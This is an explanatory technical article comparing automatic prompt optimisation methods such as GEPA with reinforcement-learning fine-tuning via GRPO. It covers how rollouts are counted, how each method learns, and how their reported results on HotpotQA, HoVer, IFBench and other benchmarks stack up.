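# Prompt optimisation versus reinforcement-learning fine-tuning: sample efficiency, performance ceilings and cost

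## What are the two ways of adapting a model, and how is their cost in trials counted?

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes for a given input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its prompt, the instructions and examples placed before the input. Changing either can improve the model's performance on a particular job. Prompt optimisation automatically searches for instructions or examples that raise the score of a frozen model, one whose weights don't change. Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning changes the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely.

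Both methods learn by trial and error, and trials take time and money, so it matters which method improves performance more per trial. Some tests favour prompt optimisation and others favour fine-tuning. Part of this disagreement is real, and part arises because "samples", "steps" and "trials" mean quite different things in different papers.

### One task, two things to change

HotpotQA, a public collection of about 113,000 questions about Wikipedia, is a convenient running example because its questions draw on more than one article. Suppose a question asks for the population of the whole region that contains a small parish. A search with the question itself finds the article on the parish, which mentions that the parish is in Madeira. The population figure is in another article, which can only be found with a second search, for the population of the Madeira archipelago.

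In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) adapted a system that works this way. The system searches with the question, and the model summarises the results. The model then writes a second query from the question and the summary, the system searches again, and the model answers. A program like this, which calls a language model one or more times and often uses tools such as search, is called a compound system. Each call has its own prompt, but all the calls use the same weights. The prompt for the second query was originally a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Their prompt optimiser, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), expanded it into a page of advice on looking for what the first search missed, with the Madeira case as an example. RL fine-tuning would have left the prompt unchanged and adjusted the model's weights so that it wrote better queries.

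A rollout is one complete attempt by the system at one question, together with its score. The score is called the reward, and in the simplest case it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scoring program can also return text. On HotpotQA, it lists the documents the system still had to find. GEPA uses that list in a step called reflection, in which a language model reads the attempts and the feedback and proposes a revised prompt.

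Agrawal and colleagues put both methods under one objective. Write Π for the system's prompts, Θ for its weights and Φ(x; Π, Θ) for the answer it produces to question x:

maximise over Π and Θ: E[ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ], subject to: number of rollouts ≤ B

Here m is the information needed to score a response, such as the correct answer, μ is the score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all the questions the system might be given, including those not used for learning. Experimenters can't observe this average directly, so they estimate it by held-out accuracy, the score on examples used neither for learning nor for choosing among candidates.

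Prompt optimisation searches over Π with Θ fixed, while RL fine-tuning changes Θ with Π fixed. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *P²O* that weights are continuous and can be adjusted in small steps along a gradient, whereas prompts are strings of words, so the optimiser has to propose a new string and test it. The objective also allows both to be changed, as *P²O* goes on to do.

The formula measures cost only by B, the number of rollouts. It omits the computing used for weight updates and the model calls that write new prompts, so two methods with the same B can cost very different amounts.

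### How GRPO turns scores into weight changes

The RL side of most of these comparisons is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, and rewards the model for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. One step goes like this:

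1. Draw a few questions from the training set and let the current model attempt each of them G times. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ.
2. Score every attempt, which gives rewards r_1 to r_G for each question.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the G rewards for that question.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens (word pieces) of attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much the update can gain from shifting any one token's probability. Many versions also penalise the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's.
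5. Draw new questions and repeat with the changed model.

If two of eight attempts at a question earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives the same number, so if an attempt ends in a wrong answer, training makes even a well-chosen second query less likely, along with the rest of the attempt.

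*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the general formula for right-or-wrong scores. If a share q of the group succeeds, each success receives √((1−q)/q) and each failure −√(q/(1−q)), so a lone success among eight would get +2.65. (Some implementations, such as Koyluoglu's in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), divide by the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which changes the figures for two successes in eight to +1.62 and −0.54.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats dividing by the standard deviation as a bias, because a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Even so, the total size of a group's advantages, ignoring sign, is largest when half the attempts succeed.

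If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. A KL penalty may still pull the weights back towards the starting model, but it adds no information about the question.

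This is common. Koyluoglu had a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any training. On 51.4% of the problems, the attempts were either all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts gives no signal with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. At p = 0.05, that is 66% for eight attempts and still 54% for twelve, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help at all.

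Pass@k, a widely used statistic, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1−p)^k, so the term (1−p)^G is 1 − pass@G. Benchmarks report the average of pass@k over problems. A model with p = 0.05 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@8 of 34%, so GRPO with groups of eight gets a learning signal from such a problem about one time in three.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups but leaves the weights frozen. A language model compares the attempts in a group and writes the lessons into the prompt. On 51 web-search questions, the lessons lowered QwQ-32B's pass@1 from 27.5% to 25.5% and raised its pass@3 from 43.1% to 45.1%. Each change amounts to one question, so the result does little more than illustrate how the two measures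 differ.

Their method also skips groups in which all attempts score the same, although freezing the model does not require this. On the two-search task, eight failed attempts still come with eight lists of missing documents, which a reflecting model can read.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Step 4 can use full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while two factors of rank 16 have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on the training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3 with 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters, and other work in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed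 it on Llama-2-7B. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that in RL, LoRA performs comparably to full fine-tuning even at minimal ranks, perhaps because RL updates need little capacity.

This matters for how fair the comparisons are, because Agrawal and colleagues used rank-16 LoRA for GRPO on their compound systems. They also ran GRPO with full fine-tuning on a two-search version of another benchmark, HoVer, and found a similar gap between GRPO and GEPA. This gives some reassurance that the comparisons are fair, but it comes from only one task.

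### What counts as a trial

The phrase "just a few dozen training samples" in the abstract of the paper by Cai and colleagues refers to the number of problems, which is much smaller than the number of trials. In the mathematics experiment, the model attempted each of 100 problems five times in each of three passes over the set, for a total of 100 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 rollouts. The procedure also used further model calls, which don't count as rollouts, to summarise the attempts and extract lessons from them. The same run had only three optimisation steps.

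The two-search task shows how far the units can drift apart within a single comparison. These are the figures for HotpotQA in the experiments of Agrawal and colleagues with the model Qwen3-8B:

| Unit | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 150 | 150 |
| Validation questions | 300 | 300 |
| Rollouts, as published | 24,000 | 6,871 |
| Rollouts used for learning | 24,000 | roughly 400 |
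| Weight updates | 25, read literally | 0 |
| Reflection calls | 0 | 64 |

GRPO's total of 24,000 comes from 12 attempts at each of 4 questions per step, over 500 steps. With only 150 training questions, each came up about 13 times and received about 160 attempts. The setup accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each weight update, so there were far fewer updates than steps. If those are the same steps as the 500, the weights were updated only 25 times.

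GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which means scoring candidate prompts to choose among them. For each reflection call, the system attempts three training questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. Sixty-four calls therefore account for about 384 rollouts, and nearly all the rest must be validation. Across the six tasks, GEPA reached its best performance after between 79 and 737 training rollouts. On four of the tasks, it matched GRPO's best validation score after only 102, 32, 6 and 179 training rollouts. These counts exclude validation, so they leave out most of the rollouts that a user would have to pay for in each search.

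The published totals also treat validation differently. GEPA's total includes it, but GRPO's is exactly the product of attempts, questions and steps, so it leaves out the validation done every 20 steps and understates GRPO's rollouts. If each of those 25 checks ran once through all 300 questions, they would add 7,500 rollouts.

The headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" also favours GEPA, because it counts only the rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best prompt but counts GRPO's entire run. The figure comes from IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and used 3,593 in total. GRPO used 24,000, which is about 35 times the first number and a little under 7 times the second. Both ratios are correct, but nobody knows at the outset when GEPA will find its best prompt.

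A run can also use many training examples with only a few rollouts on each. One of Koyluoglu's configurations used eight problems per step with eight attempts each, for 250 steps. That is 16,000 rollouts, the same order of magnitude as GRPO on HotpotQA, but they covered up to 2,000 problems from a pool of nearly 38,000, and hardly any problem came up twice. The HotpotQA run is the relevant precedent when labelled examples are scarce, as they often are for a company with a specialised task, but it may not be when examples are plentiful and each attempt is expensive.

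Some RL variants generate rollouts they never train on. DAPO discards groups of rollouts that provide no learning signal and samples more until the batch is full. Koyluoglu found that DAPO had to generate about twice as many rollouts as a method that predicts useful problems in advance to reach the same accuracy. Counting only the rollouts used in updates would leave out the discarded ones.

Lu and colleagues' accounting is tidier. In each pass over 5,000 problems, their method uses up to 10,000 rollouts for prompt search, or two per problem, and six more per problem for RL. They therefore compare it with plain GRPO at both six and eight attempts per problem. At eight attempts, ten passes take 400,000 rollouts, so the 24,000 in the HotpotQA run is modest for RL.

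The monetary cost depends on the length of the rollouts as well as their number, so even an accurate rollout count is not enough to estimate it. In the version where the model could run code, Cai and colleagues' 1,500 rollouts and the calls that drew lessons from them used 38 million input tokens and 6.6 million output tokens, or about 25,000 and 4,400 per rollout. This cost about $18 at the prices of the time. A one-line classification task might use a few hundred tokens per attempt, so the same number of rollouts would cost a small fraction of that.

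## How does a prompt optimiser learn from so few trials?

On HotpotQA, GEPA learned its page of search advice from roughly 400 training rollouts, while GRPO trained on 24,000. GEPA can learn from fewer rollouts partly because a written record of an attempt can show where it went wrong, while a score shows only whether it worked. This requires a model that can make sense of the record. Most of GEPA's rollouts still produce only scores, which GEPA needs to decide which of its rewrites to keep.

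### One turn of GEPA's loop

GEPA starts from a compound system with simple prompts, a set of examples, a rollout budget and a scoring function that can return text as well as a number. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the search has eight steps:

1. Split the examples into a feedback set, which supplies the lessons, and a validation set, which serves only to compare prompts. Score the original prompts on the whole validation set.
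2. Pick a candidate from the pool. A candidate is a complete set of prompts, one for each module (each place where the program calls a language model). At first the pool holds only the original.
3. Draw a minibatch of three examples from the feedback set and run the candidate on them.
4. Collect the traces, meaning each module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, together with the scores and any text from the scoring function.
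5. Choose one module, taking the modules in rotation. Show a language model that module's prompt, the traces and the feedback, and ask for a better prompt.
6. Run the system with the new prompt on the same three examples. Discard the rewrite unless the average score rises.
7. If it rises, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.
8. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

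The text in step 4 varies widely between tasks. On IFBench, it describes which constraints the answer met and which it broke. On PUPA, where the system must get help from an outside model without leaking a user's personal details, it is only a breakdown of the score into answer quality and leakage. For coding tasks, it can include the compiler's error messages, which ordinary RL reduces to a reward of zero.

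In step 5, GEPA uses a fixed request to have the model find task-specific facts and copy them into the prompt, because the system may not have them later. The model must also include any strategy that would work on other examples. For the second search on HotpotQA, this produced lines such as "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1", each of which changes every later query.

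Each rewrite starts from an earlier prompt, so lessons can accumulate. In a PUPA run with GPT-4.1 Mini, the original two-sentence prompt scored 82.26. The next prompt in the line leading to the best one added rules for replacing names, dates and places with general terms, and scored 90.99. The next two scored 94.44 and 94.67, so most of the gain came with the first rewrite.

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how much this accumulation helps. They ran 1,750 short searches on nine tasks and compared rewriting the best prompt so far with going back to the original prompt in every round. With GPT-4.1 Mini on the seven main tasks, held-out accuracy averaged 51.5% when the rewriting model saw no feedback. It rose to 63.3% when the model saw four failures but started from the original prompt each time, and to 94.6% when it saw four failures and started from the best prompt so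 far. Searches that went back to the original prompt reached only 78.9% even when the model saw a summary of every failure.

The difference arises because the inherited prompt keeps the rules it has already gained, and because the cases it now solves are no longer failures, so the next four failures are often new. Yang and Shi designed most of these tasks around rules missing from the original prompt, which favours accumulating rules. On two tasks where the model already did well without feedback, inheritance made almost no difference.

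### Pareto selection

Step 2 leaves open which candidate to pick. The obvious choice is the one with the highest average, but then one early success becomes the parent of every later rewrite. If none of them improves on it, the search spends the rest of its budget there. GEPA instead looks at which candidates do best on each validation example. Take three candidates and four tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Best on | Chance of selection |
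|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | tasks 1 and 4 | 2/5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | tasks 2 and 4 | 2/5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | task 3 | 1/5 |

GEPA first removes any dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. A candidate scoring 1, 0, 0, 0 would be removed, because A equals it on task 1 and beats it on task 4. None of A, B and C dominates another, so all three stay and form the Pareto front. GEPA then picks one at random, weighting each by the number of tasks on which it is best or ties for best, so the odds for A, B and C are 2:2:1. A greedy search would never choose C, because it has the lowest average. But only C solves task 3, so its prompt may contain something the others lack.

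A prompt may also be on the Pareto front because of one lucky answer, since the model samples its answers at random and GEPA scores each candidate only once per validation example.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which prompt to revise, using Qwen3-8B. The original prompts averaged 48.84 across HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. Pareto selection raised that average by 12.44 points, greedy selection by 6.05, and beam search, which keeps the four best candidates, by 5.11. Pareto selection beat greedy selection on every task, by between 4 and 8 points. On IFBench, the prompts from greedy selection scored 30.44, below the originals' 36.90. Since the rest of the loop was the same in all three versions, about half of GEPA's gain in this experiment depended on how it chose which prompt to revise.

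Greedy selection can be good enough in a short search, though, because there is little time to get stuck. Yang and Shi's searches allowed at most eight full evaluations. One of their tasks was a 12-category version of Banking77, in which the model sorts bank customers' queries into categories whose exact names appear only in the feedback. Their greedy search reached 37.2% accuracy, against 66.4% for GEPA. They traced much of the gap to GEPA's instruction to copy facts into the prompt, and added a similar sentence to their own search. Its accuracy rose to 85.6%, with 43% of GEPA's median token use, and its final prompts named 11.7 of the 12 categories on average instead of 5.6. On a translation task where the original prompt already listed every option, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 59.2%.

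Pareto selection keeps complementary prompts in the pool but doesn't combine them, so GEPA has an optional merge step. If two candidates descend from the same ancestor and have improved different modules, the merge takes the improved prompt for each module. Over six tasks, merging raised the average score from 65.22 to 66.36 with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it from 54.85 to 52.40 with Qwen3-8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came at the wrong time for Qwen3-8B, since they used the same settings for both models.

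### Comparing attempts in words

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* draws its lessons from several attempts at the same problem. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model writes a summary of each one. It then reads the summaries alongside its current library of lessons, explains why some attempts did better, and condenses the explanation into a short piece of advice. GRPO would instead calculate a number for each attempt at this point.

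After the batch, the model reviews the new advice and adds, modifies or deletes a lesson in the library, or leaves the library unchanged. The library then goes into the prompt for the next batch. Unlike GEPA, the method uses a revised library without first checking that it raises the score. This saves rollouts, but a bad lesson stays in the prompt until a later revision removes it.

Cai and colleagues removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. They used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a code tool on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and averaged 32 attempts per problem:

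| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without the learning process | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Learned from one attempt per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Learned from five attempts, without correct answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned from five attempts, with correct answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

Advice that the model wrote without practice didn't help. Most of the improvement required both the comparison within groups and the correct answers. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, which is more than the whole gain on AIME 2024.

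### MIPROv2 and TextGrad

MIPROv2, a widely used prompt optimiser, collects examples of successful runs, has a language model draft several instructions, and then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, it prepared 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each module has that many, a two-module system has 18⁴, or about 105,000, possible combinations. MIPROv2 can't try them all, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts from the scores so far which combinations are worth testing next. The search learns only from these scores, and MIPROv2 doesn't read failed runs.

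TextGrad loosely imitates backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing an error signal backwards through each stage of a calculation. In TextGrad, the stages are the system's model calls. A language model criticises the final output, and TextGrad passes the criticism back through the earlier calls until each prompt has a suggested change. Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Context Learning*, group TextGrad with GEPA as methods that reflect on attempts and then edit the prompt. They point out that a written critique can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient can't.

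With GPT-4.1 Mini and similar rollout budgets, MIPROv2 raised the average score over six tasks by 5.64 points, TextGrad by 6.11 and GEPA by 12.19. TextGrad received the same written feedback as GEPA, except for comments on individual modules, but barely beat MIPROv2, which searches by score. TextGrad always revises the current best candidate, as the greedy version of GEPA does. Written feedback alone therefore doesn't explain GEPA's results, and its search method seems to matter about as much.

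The ranking of GEPA and MIPROv2 also varies with the model. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared them on five benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B, GEPA averaged 43.02 and MIPROv2 40.86, but with Llama-3.1-8B, MIPROv2 averaged 22.57 and GEPA 21.29.

### How much information an attempt carries

The case for written feedback has a simple mathematical core. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. The average information in learning whether it succeeded is its entropy:

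H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

This is at most one bit, reached only when p = 0.5. For groups of eight attempts, *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates 1 bit per attempt when four succeed, about 0.81 when two do and 0.54 when one does. At a 5% success rate, the figure falls to 0.29. If every reward is a pass or a fail, GRPO's 24,000 rollouts can supply at most 24,000 bits, or 3,000 bytes, which is about the size of a page of plain text.

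Feedback that includes the right answer can carry much more information than feedback that only marks an answer right or wrong. If a model guesses at random which of 12 equally likely categories a query belongs to, learning whether the guess was right provides 0.41 bits on average. Learning the correct category provides log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, nearly nine times as much. The gap is wider if the optimiser hasn't been given the category names, because even a long series of failures reveals almost nothing about them. In Yang and Shi's Banking77 searches, rewrites made without feedback scored zero.

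A trace can also show which part of an attempt caused it to fail. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it needs many attempts to distinguish a good first search from a bad second one. A model reading the trace may immediately detect that the second query only repeated the question.

These figures are upper limits on what a learner could extract. Most of the text in a long trace is irrelevant to improving the prompt, and a reflecting model may draw the wrong conclusion from the rest. Rewards lose information too. For example, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

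A bigger problem for the comparison with RL is that the argument isn't specific to prompts, since written feedback can also train weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to predict the feedback, in addition to rewarding it for success. Its theoretical analysis covers early training with a fixed set of rollouts. When successes are rare, with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of learning from reward alone is at most proportional to √ε, so a hundredfold drop in the success rate can cut it tenfold. Predicting the feedback teaches the model things it would barely learn from the rare rewards.

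*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) instead uses the feedback to create a better-informed teacher, and trains the model to imitate that teacher without seeing the feedback. This assumes that the teacher is at least as good as the model it trains.

In the experiments comparing the two methods, GEPA adjusted prompts using text feedback, while GRPO adjusted weights using only scores. The richer feedback may be part of the reason GEPA needed fewer rollouts, and a version of RL that used the same text might need fewer too.

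### What the reflecting model has to know

The less the feedback explains about a failure, the more capable the reflecting model has to be. A compiler error, for example, is useful only to a model that can program.

Yang and Shi found no clear gain from replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model on three tasks. Accuracy changed by between −6.9 and +0.2 points across five versions of the search. But their feedback usually gave the expected answer or a grading guide, so the rewriting model mostly had to copy and organise information.

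Failures are harder to diagnose on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, because any one of many steps may be the cause. Vassilyev and colleagues tried Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of size, both for diagnosing failures and for editing the prompt. On the harder AppWorld test, the best combination was Opus as the diagnostician and Sonnet as the editor, which scored 74.1%. On the easier AppWorld test and on BrowseComp+, a web research benchmark, Haiku and Sonnet together did as well as or better than several combinations with Opus as the diagnostician. Sonnet was the most consistent editor across the tests. Vassilyev and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that a very capable model may read too much into a diagnosis instead of simply carrying it out.

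Small models that have to diagnose their own mistakes get mixed results. Zhou and Cheng used two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 9 billion, and had each solve the tasks, reflect on its failures and rewrite the prompts. GEPA did better than the original prompt in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and worse in the other five.

Feedback can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD processor. Even with ten rounds of corrections, its programs used only 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. GEPA's feedback could include the passages of the technical manual relevant to each failure. With a single prompt evolved by GEPA, the same agent reached 26.85% without access to the manual while it worked. GPT-4o still had to understand the manual to learn from it. GEPA learned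 from the same programming tasks on which it was scored, so this result is weak evidence of how well the prompt would work on new tasks.

### Why most rollouts go on validation

On HotpotQA, GEPA used enough validation rollouts for about 21 passes through the validation set, including one to score the original prompts. So roughly 20 of the 64 rewrites passed the check in step 6, and each of those then took another 300 rollouts to validate. Testing prompts also used most of the tokens. On seven prompt tasks, Yang and Shi found that reflection used only 2% to 15% of GEPA's tokens, while the minibatch checks and validation used the rest.

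GEPA does so much validation because three examples are a poor test of a new prompt. If a rewrite made no difference and every answer had a 50% chance of being correct, the new prompt would still beat the old one on three examples 34% of the time. In practice the figure would usually be lower, since some questions are easy or hard for both prompts and produce ties. Many useless rewrites will still pass, so the larger validation set is needed to filter them out.

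GEPA uses only the scores from validation rollouts. Reading traces can explain how it proposes good rewrites after a few hundred attempts, but it then uses thousands of validation scores to find out which rewrites are good. The information argument therefore applies much less to choosing among rewrites than to proposing them.

Zhou and Cheng tried to reduce validation by delaying it. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts using only the three-example check, and lets a prompt become a parent before full validation. It then validates 20 of the 100 and returns the best. It scored higher than GEPA, on a budget of 30 full validations, in eight of ten comparisons when it chose which prompts to validate almost entirely at random, and in nine when a small neural network chose them. Neither way of choosing was clearly better, so the network added little. The evidence is suggestive at best, because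 most of the margins over GEPA were a few points on tests of 300 questions or fewer, and the comparisons didn't match total resource use.

Some minibatches are wasted as well. If a prompt solves 80% of the examples, 51% of random batches of three contain no failure, and GEPA runs the system three times with nothing to correct. Zhou and Cheng require at least one failure in every batch. *AdaGEPA* (2026) uses existing scores to replace at most one example in the batch with one that targets the current prompt's weaknesses, so the swap needs no extra model calls.

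### Which parts of the optimiser matter

Vassilyev and colleagues carried out the broadest test of the separate parts. They started from ACE, an optimiser that keeps a structured playbook of rules in the prompt and edits individual rules after reflecting on a failure. They added six components one at a time, then combined all six and removed them one at a time. The tests covered AppWorld, BrowseComp+ and RewardBench2, in which the model ranks responses. AppWorld has two test sets and they used two agent models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, which makes eight conditions in all:

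| Component | What it does | Better than ACE when added | Worse when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured diagnosis | Makes the reflecting model classify the failure, find its cause and identify what the playbook lacks | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Running record | Keeps a log of past edits and the reasons for them | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Grouped attempts | Compares a success and a failure on the same task | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
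| Batching | Uses up to three failures per revision instead of one | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Failure replay | Brings back tasks that the agent failed earlier | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Annotated attempt | Repeats the task while the agent notes which rules it used | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Vassilyev and colleagues conclude that precise diagnosis matters more than the number of attempts, but their results only partly support this. Structured diagnosis and the running record support it, since neither needs extra attempts at the task. But grouping several attempts at the same task helped just as often as structured diagnosis. It also gave the largest single gain over ACE, 15.1 points for GPT-5.4 Nano on RewardBench2. Similarly, in the ablation of Training-Free GRPO, learning from one attempt per problem lost most of the benefit. More attempts seem worthwhile when they let the reflecting model compare a success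 with a failure on the same task.

Using all the components together beat adding any single one in only two of the eight conditions. Batching helped on AppWorld but lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score by 6 points on BrowseComp+, where the failures had less in common and the editing model had to reconcile conflicting advice.

Prompt optimisers also lose earlier gains, because an edit that fixes one failure can undo the fix for another. Over 30 rounds on 57 AppWorld development tasks, every version of the optimiser solved each task at least once, but the best single playbook solved only 93.0% of them. The running record reduced this problem by showing the editor why earlier changes had been made. With it, the optimiser had solved every task at least once by round 10.

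How much these components help depends heavily on the starting prompt. On the harder AppWorld test, ACE finished at 44.2% and the full set of components at 72.4% when both started from an empty playbook. When both started from a good playbook, the full set was only 0.9 points ahead.

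## Has prompt optimisation beaten reinforcement learning in a direct test?

Prompt optimisation has beaten reinforcement learning in at least one direct test. With the open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA outscored GRPO on five of six tasks while using about a sixth as many rollouts. But nearly all of its lead came from two closely related search tasks, on which GRPO had barely improved the model. Training-Free GRPO is often quoted as another success for prompting, but it compares a prompted model with RL-trained models a twentieth of its size. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA and RL on the same model, and RL usually finished with the higher score.

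### Six tasks with Qwen3-8B

Agrawal and colleagues started both methods from the same model, the same six systems and the same training questions. Two of the tasks involve searching Wikipedia: HotpotQA, and HoVer, in which the system has up to three searches to find every article needed to check a claim. IFBench tests precise instructions and PUPA tests privacy. The other two are mathematics tests, AIME 2025 and the mathematics part of LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions. These are the held-out scores:

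| Task | Test examples | Original | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA minus GRPO | GEPA's total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 300 | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | +19.00 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 300 | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | +13.66 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 221 | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | +5.19 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 294 | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | +2.73 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | +0.69 | 1,839 |
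| AIME 2025 | 30, five attempts each | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | +5.94 | 3,936 |

(GRPO's six scores actually average 48.97, so the published average is very slightly low.)

GEPA's average lead of 5.9 points comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, the lead averages 0.65 points. The HotpotQA and HoVer results are weaker evidence than two unrelated successes would be, because both are search tasks with similar setups. Agrawal and colleagues built the HotpotQA system by changing only the last step of the HoVer system, and on both tasks the feedback lists the documents still to be found.

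Still, GEPA's leads on HotpotQA and HoVer are both too large to be luck in the choice of test questions. On HotpotQA, the GEPA system got 187 of 300 questions right and the GRPO system got 130. Even if the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points. The HotpotQA lead is nearly five times that, and the HoVer lead is more than three times.

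Most of the other gaps could easily be noise. The lead on IFBench is about eight questions, which is less than one standard error, and the lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question. GRPO's win on AIME is also weak evidence. The model attempted each problem five times, which reduces the luck in single attempts, but there were only 30 problems and GRPO won by the equivalent of less than two.

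Luck also affects how well a method learns in any one run, and the published results give one score for each method on each task, with no spread over repeated runs. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) states this limit for its own GEPA experiment, which raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. A single run can show that its prompt works on new problems, but not that another run would find an equally good one.

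GEPA+Merge, which adds an optional step that merges prompts at most five times per run, gives a rough idea of how much the result could vary. On IFBench it scored 28.23, 10 points below plain GEPA and nearly 8 below GRPO. On PUPA it scored 86.26, just below GRPO. If Agrawal and colleagues had tested only this version, GRPO would have scored higher on three of the six tasks, although GEPA+Merge would still have led by 3.5 points on average.

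The result also doesn't hold for every prompt optimiser. MIPROv2 beat GRPO by 12 points on HotpotQA and by almost 9 on HoVer, but it trailed by 18 on AIME and was slightly behind on average.

### How many fewer rollouts?

Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA about as many rollouts as MIPROv2 used on each task, so its budget wasn't based on GRPO's. The headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" rollouts comes from IFBench and compares GRPO's complete run with only part of GEPA's. Over complete runs, GRPO used 3.4 times as many rollouts as GEPA on HoVer, 13 times as many on the two mathematics tasks, and 6.1 times as many on average. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they kept the 35x figure but changed GEPA's largest lead from "20%" to 19 percentage points, which matches the HotpotQA row.

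They also measured how many rollouts GEPA needed to match GRPO's best validation score. It needed between 243 and 1,179, including validation, which is 20 to 99 times fewer than the 24,000 in GRPO's full run. But GRPO may have reached that score long before its run ended. They checked its validation score every 960 rollouts and used these checks for early stopping. If GRPO's best checkpoint came at step 100, for example, it had used only 4,800 rollouts by then, and the ratio should be calculated from that number.

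A factor of six is still a strong result for a method that also scored higher, provided that GRPO was working properly.

### Did GRPO get a fair chance?

After 24,000 rollouts, GRPO had gained three questions out of 300 on HotpotQA and lost the equivalent of three out of 294 on IFBench. These results look more suspicious next to those of MIPROv2, which gained 13 points on HotpotQA with the same model, Qwen3-8B, learning only from scores and using fewer than 7,000 rollouts. So the model could already do much better on this task with the right instructions and examples, and scores alone were enough to find them.

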